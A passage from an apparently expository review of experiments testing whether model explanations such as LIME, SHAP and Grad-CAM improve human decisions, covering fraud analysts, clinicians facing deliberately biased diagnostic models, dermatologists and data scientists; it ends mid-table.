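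The selection of comments limits the result. On a random sample, which would be mostly harmless comments, the same model picked the right band 86% of the time. People who worked with it on such a sample might trust it more and read its highlights differently.

### Incomes and reoffending

Alufaisan and colleagues tested explanations on two datasets about real people. In one task, 150 participants read census records and judged whether each person's income was high or low. In the other, 150 read about criminal defendants, including their age and number of prior offences, and judged whether each defendant had reoffended within two years. The model's average accuracy was about 84% on income and 69% on reoffending. Participants saw the right answer after each of their 50 cases, so they could learn when to trust the model.

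The explanations were anchors, rules that list enough features of a case to determine the model's prediction almost regardless of its other features. One such rule might be that the model predicts a high income for anyone with a doctorate who works more than 50 hours a week. In earlier research, people predicted a model's behaviour more precisely from such rules than from feature scores.

On the income task, people who saw the model's predictions were more accurate than people without a model, whether the predictions came with anchors (p<0.001) or alone (p<0.01). Adding anchors to the predictions brought no significant improvement (p=0.28), so an experiment without the predictions-only group would have made the explanations look successful. On the reoffending task, people were 63.7% accurate without a model, and neither predictions nor anchors made a significant difference.

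Participants followed the model more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some sense of its mistakes, but the anchors did not improve that sense. Only 14 of the 200 people who had a model were more accurate than the model. Ten saw predictions without anchors and four saw both.

The experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues is good evidence against a large benefit from anchors, but it could easily have missed a benefit of two or three points. They argue that their null result was not due to a lack of statistical power, but they designed the experiment to detect medium-sized effects, with 50 people in each group. If scores varied as much as they did among unaided people on the reoffending task, a comparison between two groups would reliably detect only differences of about five points or more.

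### Why the explanations added so little

Bansal and colleagues think their explanations were convincing rather than informative. LIME finds the words that support the model's label whether or not the label is right, and even a negative review usually contains a few positive words. The problem was worse for the law questions, because the researchers deliberately wrote a plausible argument for every wrong answer. If explanations for wrong answers look as good as explanations for right ones, they give people a reason to agree with the model but don't help them judge whether it is right.

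People also seldom used the explanations to check the model. Bansal and colleagues coded participants' descriptions of how they had worked. In these, 138 participants mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 described using them to test the model's reasoning. Others used the highlights to read faster. Participants saw the model's answer before forming their own, which may have anchored them to it and discouraged checking. Bansal and colleagues suggest showing the answer later, though this would reduce the time people save.

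In the toxic-comment study, Carton and colleagues point out that participants could usually see for themselves which words might offend. Their task was to predict how many people would take offence, and highlighting words in red doesn't help with that. Alufaisan and colleagues cite older research on decision-making, which found that more information, even when relevant, does not always lead to better decisions. They also suggest that explanations may help only with material that people find highly intuitive, such as photographs of food.

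One objection to the experiment by Bansal and colleagues is that judging reviews is too easy for explanations to matter. Anyone who reads a beer review can tell roughly how much the writer liked the beer, and the explanation highlights words the reader can already see. The confidence score was also hard to improve on, because 7 of the model's 8 mistakes in each set of reviews were in the half it was less confident about. An explanation could have helped mainly by letting people tell the 7 wrong labels in that half from the 18 right ones.

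Difficulty can't be the whole answer, because explanations also failed to help with answering law questions and predicting reoffending, where people had much more room to improve. It seems to matter more whether the explanation gives people something they lack. *BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of help with more than 450 people who moderated toxic posts. Its explanations stated in a sentence the prejudice that a post implied, which a reader in a hurry might miss. On hard toxic posts, explanations by human experts improved people's performance by 7.2%, and machine-written ones by 2.4%. These results are evidence that a good hint can help with a hard task, but not that people benefit from understanding the model, because the explanations interpret the post and do not describe how a model works.

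Some researchers now try to build this requirement into the explanation method. *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making* adapts SHAP to highlight information that complements what the person already uses. Another possibility is that the people in these experiments knew too little about the subject to recognise a bad reason. Bansal and colleagues describe a readable model of pneumonia risk that had learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. Medical experts could see from the model's workings that this was a spurious correlation, but a crowd worker might well have accepted it.

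## Fraud analysts and explanation tools tested twice

Crowd workers may know too little to recognise a bad explanation, but people who review card payments for a living should know enough. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues tested three explanation methods on three professional fraud analysts. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues then brought the same analysts back for a larger experiment, closer to their daily work, and reported it in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (posted in 2022, published in 2024).

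### The first experiment

The analysts review orders for a large online retailer. A model gives each payment a risk score, and the system automatically approves low-risk payments and declines high-risk ones. The analysts decide the cases in between, where the score is least conclusive. Jesus and colleagues selected 1,300 past payments from this middle band so that half were fraudulent.

The analysts first judged 200 payments using only the transaction details, such as the shipping address and billing email. They then judged 200 with the model's score as well, and finally 900 with the score and an explanation. Of the explanations, 300 came from LIME, 300 from SHAP and 300 from TreeInterpreter, a feature-attribution tool for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, with those that raised the suspicion of fraud in red and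 those that lowered it in green.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

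The score made the analysts faster (p<0.01) but less accurate (p=0.08, significant at the 10% level that Jesus and colleagues had chosen). With explanations, accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 points higher than with the score alone, but not significantly so. Jesus and colleagues had planned the number of payments to detect differences of 15 points, so they could easily have missed a real gain of this size. Adding explanations to the score did not significantly change decision times.

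The three methods often gave different explanations for the same score. SHAP and LIME had only 41% of their listed features in common. One feature appeared in 89.7% of LIME's explanations, and a feature listed for nearly every payment can do little to distinguish fraudulent payments from legitimate ones. The analysts rated LIME worst for helping them decide quickly.

### What the second experiment changed

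Amarasinghe and colleagues thought that two of these choices, the half-fraudulent sample and the use of accuracy, made the results hard to apply to the retailer's actual business. They kept the three explanation methods and their format, but changed the following:

- They left the mix of payments as it was in the review queue, where 15% were fraudulent.
- They measured the money the retailer lost through wrong decisions, as well as accuracy.
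- They let analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. They assumed that the colleague would decide correctly but take an extra 600 seconds.
- They added two placebo conditions. One showed randomly chosen features as the explanation, and the other showed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address.
- They used 500 payments in each of the seven conditions, asked about confidence in all of them, and interviewed the analysts afterwards.

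Like the randomly shaded words in Lai and Tan's study, the placebos help show whether people respond to an explanation's content or just to having something extra on the screen.

### Equal accuracy, different losses

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes cost a retailer more than others. When an analyst approves a fraudulent payment, the retailer refunds the cardholder, loses the goods and pays a surcharge. It may also attract more fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues put the total cost at three times the value of the payment.

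Blocking an honest sale is cheaper, because the customer may pay another way. The researchers assumed a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer, whose future business they valued at three times the payment. The expected cost is therefore 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the payment. An honest sale that goes through is worth four times the payment, counting the future business.

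Their measure, percent dollar regret, is the share of the possible revenue that wrong decisions cost the retailer. With these figures it comes to

$$\text{dollar regret} = \frac{3F + 0.8B}{4H}$$

where $F$ is the total value of the frauds that analysts approved, $B$ the value of the honest sales they blocked, and $H$ the value of all honest sales.

Suppose two analysts review the same 100 payments of $100 each, of which 15 are fraudulent. The possible revenue is 85 × $400 = $34,000. Each analyst makes ten mistakes:

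| | Frauds approved | Honest sales blocked | Accuracy | Loss | Dollar regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 8 | 2 | 90% | 8 × $300 + 2 × $80 = $2,560 | 7.5% |
| Analyst B | 2 | 8 | 90% | 2 × $300 + 8 × $80 = $1,240 | 3.6% |

Analyst A costs the retailer about twice as much as analyst B, but the comparison also depends on the size of each payment. If the two frauds that B approved had been for $600 each, B's loss would have been $4,240, and A would have been the better analyst.

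Approving all 100 payments without looking would be 85% accurate, which is higher than the analysts managed in any condition. But if the payments were all the same size, it would cost the retailer 13.2% of its possible revenue, more than the analysts lost in any condition. A researcher who judged the analysts by accuracy alone might conclude that the retailer should stop reviewing payments.

Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated the long-term costs, partly from conversations with the analysts. They report that their findings did not change when they varied these estimates.

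### Results of the second experiment

| What the analysts saw | Dollar regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
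| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

The score raised accuracy by about six points (p=0.03) but saved the retailer no appreciable money. With the score, the analysts caught about the same share of frauds as before. They blocked fewer honest sales, but those mistakes cost the retailer less than missed frauds. They also took 28 seconds less per payment (p=0.0001). Escalations, at 600 seconds each, fell from 5.9% to 2.2% of payments, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds.

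Adding explanations to the score did not significantly change dollar regret, accuracy or the share of payments escalated. Analysts took about 16 seconds longer with SHAP (p=0.01) and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter (p=0.03). Dollar regret was about the same with random features as with the real explanations. LIME had the best accuracy of the seven conditions but the worst dollar regret, although neither result differed significantly from the score alone.

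The analysts didn't make better decisions with real explanations, but they felt more confident. They chose the highest confidence rating over ten percentage points more often with real explanations than with the score alone (p<0.001). They were also less confident with random or irrelevant features than with real ones, so they apparently noticed that the placebos were worse.

The analysts also caught a smaller share of frauds with explanations, roughly 39% compared with 49% with the score alone. But 500 payments at a 15% fraud rate include only about 75 frauds, so the ten-point gap could be due to chance. It still calls for caution, because missing a fraud is more expensive than flagging a legitimate payment.

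### Did the explanations contain anything useful?

An explanation may fail because people misread it or because it contains nothing that would improve their decisions. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, tried to distinguish these causes by replacing the analysts with a second machine-learning model. They trained it on 1,000 payments to predict fraud from the transaction data, the score and the explanation, then tested it on 500 others. Its dollar regret was 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with SHAP, 10.3% with LIME and 9.7% with no explanation. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the test gave no clear evidence that the explanations contained extra information about fraud.

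This is weaker evidence than a test with people. The simulated analyst learned from few examples, and a real analyst may know things about customers or fraudsters that help her get more out of an explanation. Still, the result is plausible because a feature attribution can only direct attention to payment details already on the screen.

In interviews with Amarasinghe and colleagues, the analysts asked for that kind of direction. They wanted an interface that used the explanations to bring out the relevant details and showed how the highlighted features had corresponded to past decisions. Chen and Talwalkar describe an experiment that tested a similar idea on matching papers to reviewers, with stand-ins for the real users. Highlighting similar passages in the paper and the reviewer's profile led to better decisions than showing the model's score alone. Highlights from standard explanation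 methods made people more confident but led to worse decisions.

### What three analysts can establish

The three analysts were everyone available for this work in the retailer's review process, so the results apply quite directly to that team. Amarasinghe and colleagues adjusted their estimates of decision time for differences between the analysts and in payment value, and the slowdowns remained, which makes it less likely that one unusual analyst caused them. The results are much weaker evidence about fraud analysts in general, because each person's decisions reflect that person's habits. Having the same three analysts review a thousand more payments would reveal little about how a fourth would respond.

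Because there were only three analysts, the researchers randomised payments rather than people. Each analyst saw the data alone first, then the score, and then the explanations, so practice may account for some of the speed they gained with the score. SHAP was the first explanation they saw, and its unfamiliarity may account for some of the slowdown. The placebos came last, when the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations.

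The payments also differed between conditions, and some sets were harder than others. Martin and colleagues calculated that the fraud model's own dollar regret was 10.2% on the payments shown with TreeInterpreter and 16.4% on those shown with LIME. LIME's poor result with the analysts may therefore have little to do with its explanations. Their 90% confidence intervals for the analysts' regret run from 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone and from 7.8% to 11.6% with SHAP. The experiment provides no evidence that SHAP saves money, but these intervals are compatible with a saving of two points of revenue, which would matter to a large retailer.

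Neither experiment found that explanations made decisions significantly more accurate than the score alone did. The two therefore disagree less about accuracy than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. They describe their conclusion as drastically different from that of the earlier experiment, in which they say Jesus and colleagues attributed a significant gain in accuracy to explanations. But Jesus and colleagues state that the gain over the score alone was not significant.

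The two experiments differ more clearly on the score itself, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first and raised it by six in the second. The share of fraud in the sample can't explain this reversal unless it also changed how the analysts behaved. If the analysts in the first experiment had caught frauds and declined honest payments at the same rates in a sample with 15% fraud, the score would still have lowered their accuracy, from about 77% to about 72%. The analysts must have behaved differently the second time, perhaps because they had more experience, could escalate doubtful cases or saw a more familiar mix of payments. Chance may have contributed too.

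### Professionals in other jobs

Later field experiments outside medicine don't all agree with the fraud results. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) studied employees of a large fashion company who decide how many products to send to each store. When the employees felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations and made better decisions with an uninterpretable model than with an interpretable one that performed about equally well. After interviewing 14 employees, the researchers suggested that people who could see how the interpretable model worked overestimated their understanding of it, and so rejected good recommendations.

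*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) studied counsellors at a public employment agency who assess people's risk of long-term unemployment. Counsellors at three job centres saw the model's assessment with SHAP explanations, and counsellors at three others saw it without them. The explanations increased counsellors' confidence when they listed features that counsellors already treated as strong causes of unemployment. That is a poor reason for extra confidence if the counsellors' beliefs are wrong, but the researchers measured confidence here, not whether the assessments were right, so we can't tell from this result whether the explanations made decisions worse.

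The strongest contrary result comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), in which workers at a Siemens electronics factory each checked 200 product images for defects. All the workers saw a picture of a faultless product and the model's quality score, and a random half also saw a heatmap of where the defect might be. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on defective and on faultless products, was 88.6% with the score alone and 96.3% with the heatmap (p=0.001). Workers with the heatmap also overruled 96.9% of the model's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for the others, and took no longer.

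With 9,600 assessments at 200 per worker, the experiment had 48 participants, so it gives more evidence about differences between people than the fraud experiments can. The task also suits explanations unusually well. A worker can compare a highlighted component with the same spot on the faultless product and tell in seconds whether it is faulty. But a fraud analyst who learns that the billing address raised the risk score still has to work out whether the customer is honest.

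Senoner and colleagues did not weigh mistakes by their cost, but the heatmap would have reduced the factory's losses whichever kind of mistake costs more, because both kinds became rarer. Workers caught 93.0% of defects with the heatmap, compared with 82.0% without it, and the averages imply that they also approved about 99.6% of faultless products, compared with 95.2%.

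## Can explanations show clinicians that a diagnostic model is biased?

Heatmaps helped the Siemens workers overrule a model's mistakes, and medical regulators hope explanations will do the same for clinicians. A diagnostic model can learn a bias from its training records. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist, gives the example of data in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on it may treat being female as a sign of low risk. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

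Wiens and her colleagues tested whether such a review works, and published the experiment in the medical journal JAMA as *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey et al., 2023). They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across 13 US states, and showed them predictions from sound models and deliberately biased ones.

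### Three deliberate biases

Each clinician read nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, which gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinician judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways) was a cause. The first two vignettes had no model predictions and served as the baseline. The next six included a model's predictions, and the last included advice from a hypothetical colleague.

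The model scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100. In three of the six vignettes all the scores came from a sound model. In the other three, the score for one diagnosis was biased and the scores for the other two were not. Syfrah, a website that copies trial registrations, lists the three biases, of which each clinician met only one:

- a high pneumonia score for every patient aged 80 or over;
- a high heart-failure score for every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more;
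- a high COPD score whenever the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray.

The study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations and 231 to see only the scores. None of the clinicians knew which kind of model they were looking at. The explanation was a heat map that appeared over the X-ray whenever a score was above 50.

The researchers made the maps with Grad-CAM, a common way to produce saliency maps for neural networks. Partway through its computation, an image network holds many coarse grids, each of which records how strongly some visual pattern is present at each place in the picture. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score would rise if a pattern became slightly stronger, and uses the results as weights:

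$$\text{heat}(i,j) = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k w_k\,A_k(i,j)\Big)$$

Here $A_k(i,j)$ is the strength of pattern $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and $w_k$ is its weight. A bright area therefore marks where the network detected patterns that raised the score, but the map doesn't show which patterns they were.

### A warning outside the lungs

For a patient with pneumonia, the sound model's map highlighted part of the lung. With the biased pneumonia score, the researchers showed the map of a model they had trained to predict age. That map highlighted features such as bone density. Pneumonia is a lung infection, so clinicians who looked at the map had good reason to discard the score, even if they didn't guess that the model was responding to age.

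This makes the experiment a stronger test of error-catching than the earlier ones on beer reviews or card fraud. In the beer reviews, LIME could highlight sensible-looking words for a wrong label as easily as for a right one. In this experiment, the researchers had built the fault into the model, the explanations showed it, and the participants had the training to recognise it. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, that the team had expected clinicians to notice the problem and stop relying on the predictions.

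Biases in real models could be much harder to spot. Suppose a heart-failure model based its scores on the heart but required stronger signs of disease in women than in men to give a high score. Its heat map would highlight the heart, so a clinician who checked it would find nothing wrong.

### The heat maps did not offset the harm

The Hospitalist reports how far accuracy moved from the baseline of 73% in each condition.

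| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline, in points | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model, scores only | +2.9 | about 76% |
| Sound model, scores and heat maps | +4.4 | about 77% |
| Biased model, scores only | −11.3 | about 62% |
| Biased model, scores and heat maps | −9.1 | about 64% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heat maps reduced that loss by only 2.3 points, an improvement that Healthcare Dive reports was not statistically significant. As a rough estimate from the number of answers, if every answer were independent, the 95% margin on the difference between the groups would be about three points either way when accuracy covers all three diagnoses, and about five when it covers only the biased one. Answers from the same clinician tend to be similar, which could widen the margin. The maps may therefore have helped modestly, but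 they are unlikely to have reversed the whole loss.

By the same calculation, the 1.5-point advantage of heat maps with the sound model could also be due to chance. The University of Michigan contrasts the 4.4-point gain with heat maps with "only" 2.9 points for scores alone, which makes the maps seem more useful than the evidence supports.

Most of the harm came from lower specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. All three biases raised the model's scores, so clinicians diagnosed conditions that their patients did not have, and the heat maps did little to prevent this.

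Jabbour argues that such a plain warning had so little effect because a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Someone who has never seen a Grad-CAM map may assume that a bright patch over the collarbone means the map is imprecise. Clinicians may also have ignored the maps. Accuracy was only slightly higher with maps than without them, whether the model was sound or biased, as we would expect if few people used them.

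The experiment also gave clinicians little opportunity to learn. They saw the biased score in three vignettes, always next to two unbiased scores. A doctor who used the same tool for months might notice that it seemed to diagnose pneumonia in every patient over 80. The participants answered a web survey and were younger than average for their professions. They also treat patients rather than read scans, and radiologists might have learned more from the maps.

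### Wrong advice is hard to reject even without an explanation

Specialist training alone does not protect people from bad advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On mammograms with a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Dratsch and colleagues varied whether the advice was correct, so their results measure overreliance but not how explanations affect it.

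The same is true of *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), a trial on heart sounds published in *npj Digital Medicine*. The researchers asked 48 people to classify 40 recordings as normal or abnormal. They call the participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. They told everyone that the model was 96% accurate, but set it to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

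Half of the participants saw the model's answer before giving their own. The others classified each recording first, then saw the model's answer and could revise theirs. Both groups saw the same two pictures of each sound, which showed the recording but not the reasons for the model's answer. Schlicker and colleagues varied the quality and timing of the advice but not the explanation.

People's accuracy with the model fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The model's answers in the last block were all wrong, so people caught 58% of its errors. Answering before seeing the model's answer did not help. People who did so finished the last block with 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the model's answer first. Their initial answers had not become significantly less accurate over the experiment, so they were abandoning correct diagnoses after seeing the model's answer.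 In the apartment experiments, by contrast, the harm from visible coefficients disappeared when people priced the apartments before seeing the model.

Only six of the 48 participants mentioned declining reliability unprompted, and 18 reported it when asked directly about changes in the system. In the group that answered first, participants became less confident in their initial answers even though those answers remained as accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the model. They recommend uncertainty indicators or explanations as possible remedies, but their trial can't show whether either would work. It also doesn't show how people would respond to a slower or less complete failure, since every participant went through the same rapid decline to zero.

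### Annotated brain scans

The case for explanations is better in a study of brain scans that did vary the explanation. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, had 125 participants look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 CT scans. Each person reviewed every scan in three separate sessions, one without AI, one with a prediction, and one with a prediction and annotations on the scan. The order of these conditions was random so that practice wouldn't favour any of them.

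Gaube and colleagues report that annotated advice reduced underreliance and improved performance and confidence, especially on difficult scans that showed a bleed. It did not make people faster. The better performance fits the result from the electronics factory, where the heatmap also gave people a specific place to check.

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the figures from the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. The study included 50 radiologists and 75 less specialised clinicians or trainees, and the advice was right on 80% of cases. Correct advice with annotations raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). For a reader who is right 80% of the time, that would raise accuracy to about 88% (from odds of 4 to 1 to odds of 7.36 to 1).

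That comparison is with no AI at all, so much of the gain could come from the prediction itself, as it did in the studies of hotel reviews and income. The figure also covers only correct advice, so it doesn't show whether annotations helped readers reject the 20% that was wrong. Yesil gives only one direct comparison of annotated and plain advice, in which people rated the annotated version slightly more useful (p=0.0029).

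Gaube and colleagues also conclude that underreliance did more damage than overreliance, but this partly depends on how often the advice was right. If 40 predictions are correct and 10 are wrong, a reader who rejects a fifth of the correct ones makes eight mistakes, while one who accepts half of the wrong ones makes five. Annotations that persuade readers to agree with the model more often can therefore raise accuracy in such a study and still be dangerous with a biased model, whose errors may fall mostly on one group of patients.

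An earlier X-ray study, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), also found a benefit when the advice was correct. This help is useful, particularly for doctors without specialist training in reading images, but regulators hope for a different benefit, which is protection against wrong advice.

### More accurate, or only more confident?

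Skin cancer researchers have found gains in accuracy and confidence, but not in the same study. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) tested a system that explained its predictions by naming the lesion features that pointed to melanoma and marking where they were. Experts had annotated the training images in the same terms, so a dermatologist could check whether a named feature was present. Compared with predictions alone, the explanations significantly increased clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system. Their accuracy also rose, but not significantly.

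Practice may account for some of that confidence, because the clinicians had already judged every lesion twice before they saw the explanations. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), 116 clinicians diagnosed the same lesions in three phases, first alone, then with the prediction, and finally with the explanation.

In a later experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma significantly more accurately with explanations than with predictions alone (p=0.013). The gain did not correlate with their experience, so it did not come only from beginners catching up. This is some of the clearest evidence that explanations can improve doctors' decisions, because the baseline was doctors using the model's predictions, not doctors working unaided.

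Other favourable results are less certain. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they had Grad-CAM maps, and they read the scans about 25% faster. But they always read the scans without the maps first, so seeing them a second time could have produced both gains.

Higher confidence is useful only when the answer is correct. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* provides tentative evidence that explanations can help people adjust their confidence appropriately. Participants identified genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, then saw a prediction with or without an explanation. When the prediction was wrong, average confidence fell by 0.154 with the explanation and 0.056 without it. When the prediction was right, average confidence rose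 by 0.409 with the explanation and 0.296 without it. However, the standard errors were large, and accuracy followed a similar pattern in the two groups.

A larger study of skin disease found that explanations could also raise confidence in wrong answers. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports experiments with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Some participants saw only a prediction and its confidence. Others also saw similar images, a heat map or an explanation written by a large language model.

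HospiMedica International's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that all of the explanations made lay people more accurate, but largely because people deferred to the AI. The language model's explanations raised their confidence even when the prediction was wrong, and people often found vague reasons more convincing than specific ones. Clinicians were better at resisting wrong predictions and did best when they saw the prediction without an explanation.

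Xu concludes in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". There is good evidence that explanations can mislead beginners, but the claim that they can help experts is hard to reconcile with the finding that clinicians did best without them. The two groups also had different tasks, so expertise may not be the only reason their results differed. Lay people judged whether moles were cancerous, while clinicians listed possible diagnoses for a range of skin conditions.

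### Keeping bad predictions off the screen

If clinicians can't reliably recognise a bad prediction, a hospital could try withholding it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and a model that diagnoses the same three causes of respiratory failure. One group worked alone, another saw every prediction, and a third saw all predictions except those the researchers withheld as potentially harmful. Withholding predictions reduced the overall harm from bad advice, but clinicians missed more cases of disease.

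The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. A hospital doesn't know the true diagnosis when it needs the advice, so a real system would have to estimate which predictions were unsafe and would get some of them wrong. Jabbour recommends looking for biased behaviour before a model reaches clinicians, which makes this a job for the people who build and test the model.

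## Do explanations help data scientists choose and repair models?

Developers are better placed than clinicians to deal with a biased model because they can inspect its training data and retrain it when they find a fault. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME partly for this work and tested it in three experiments with people, all with favourable results.

### Choosing between two classifiers

The first experiment used the classifier that sorted messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" partly by words such as "Posting". Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second version after removing many of the misleading features by hand. They collected 819 web pages on each subject to see which version worked better on other text.

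| Classifier | Accuracy on messages from the same discussion groups | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who had only the messages would choose the wrong classifier. The researchers recruited crowd workers who knew something about religion but were not machine-learning experts, and asked them which classifier would do better in the real world. Each worker saw both classifiers' explanations side by side, for up to six documents, with up to six words per explanation.

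The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler method that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes. The documents were either a random selection or a set that covered as many important words as possible. For the second option, an algorithm looks for the set of documents $V$ with the highest value of

$$\text{coverage}(V) = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{words}(V)} I_j$$

where $\text{words}(V)$ are the words that appear in at least one explanation in the set, and $I_j$ is larger for words that matter in many explanations. Each word counts only once, so the algorithm gains nothing from a second document whose explanation repeats the words of the first.

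All four groups, with 100 people each, were good at picking the cleaned classifier. LIME did better than the simpler method, and the coverage algorithm did better than random selection.

But no group chose without explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues compared people's choices with picking the higher-scoring model (94.0% against 88.6%), so we don't know how well people would have done with only the documents and predictions. They may not have done very well, since Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on these messages and still missed the problem.

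Every participant also judged the same pair of classifiers. The researchers had made the better one by removing features that a person could recognise as irrelevant. The choice would be harder if the worse classifier relied on words that seemed relevant.

### Removing misleading words

In the second experiment, crowd workers tried to improve the original classifier. Each saw ten messages with ten words highlighted in each, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers then deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. The first round had ten workers, resulting in ten new classifiers. Five more people worked on each of these, which made 50, and a third round produced 250.

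The workers' deletions raised accuracy on the web pages, even though the workers did not know the pages existed. Each final classifier took three rounds and just under 11 minutes of work. When the coverage algorithm chose the messages, people removed 200 words on average, and at least half of them agreed on 174 of those words.

This is better evidence than the choice between two classifiers, because the researchers could measure whether each edit helped. But it doesn't show that people needed LIME. A simple list of the words most typical of each group would probably also have exposed "Posting", which occurred almost only in atheism messages. Nobody tested whether workers would have done as well with such a list.

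### Wolves in the snow

For the third experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again.

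The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Some students may have changed their answers because they looked twice, or because they took the repeated question as a hint that they had missed something. A group that looked twice without explanations would have shown how large this effect was. The students also never judged a sound classifier, so the explanations may have made them more suspicious of any model.

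### Data problems that data scientists missed

Ribeiro and colleagues chose faults that were easy to see in the explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested professionals on less obvious ones. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems they often faced in their work, then built these problems into a dataset and watched 11 others work with it.

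The data came from the 1994 US census, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six of the 11 used a generalized additive model, which is more flexible than a linear regression but still readable:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + f_1(\text{age}) + f_2(\text{education}) + \dots$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of a high income and $b$ is a constant. Each function $f$ depends on one feature, so a data scientist can plot it and see exactly how that feature affects the prediction. The other five used SHAP plots of a more complex model with almost the same accuracy. All 11 had a printed tutorial.

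| Problem | What the researchers did | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
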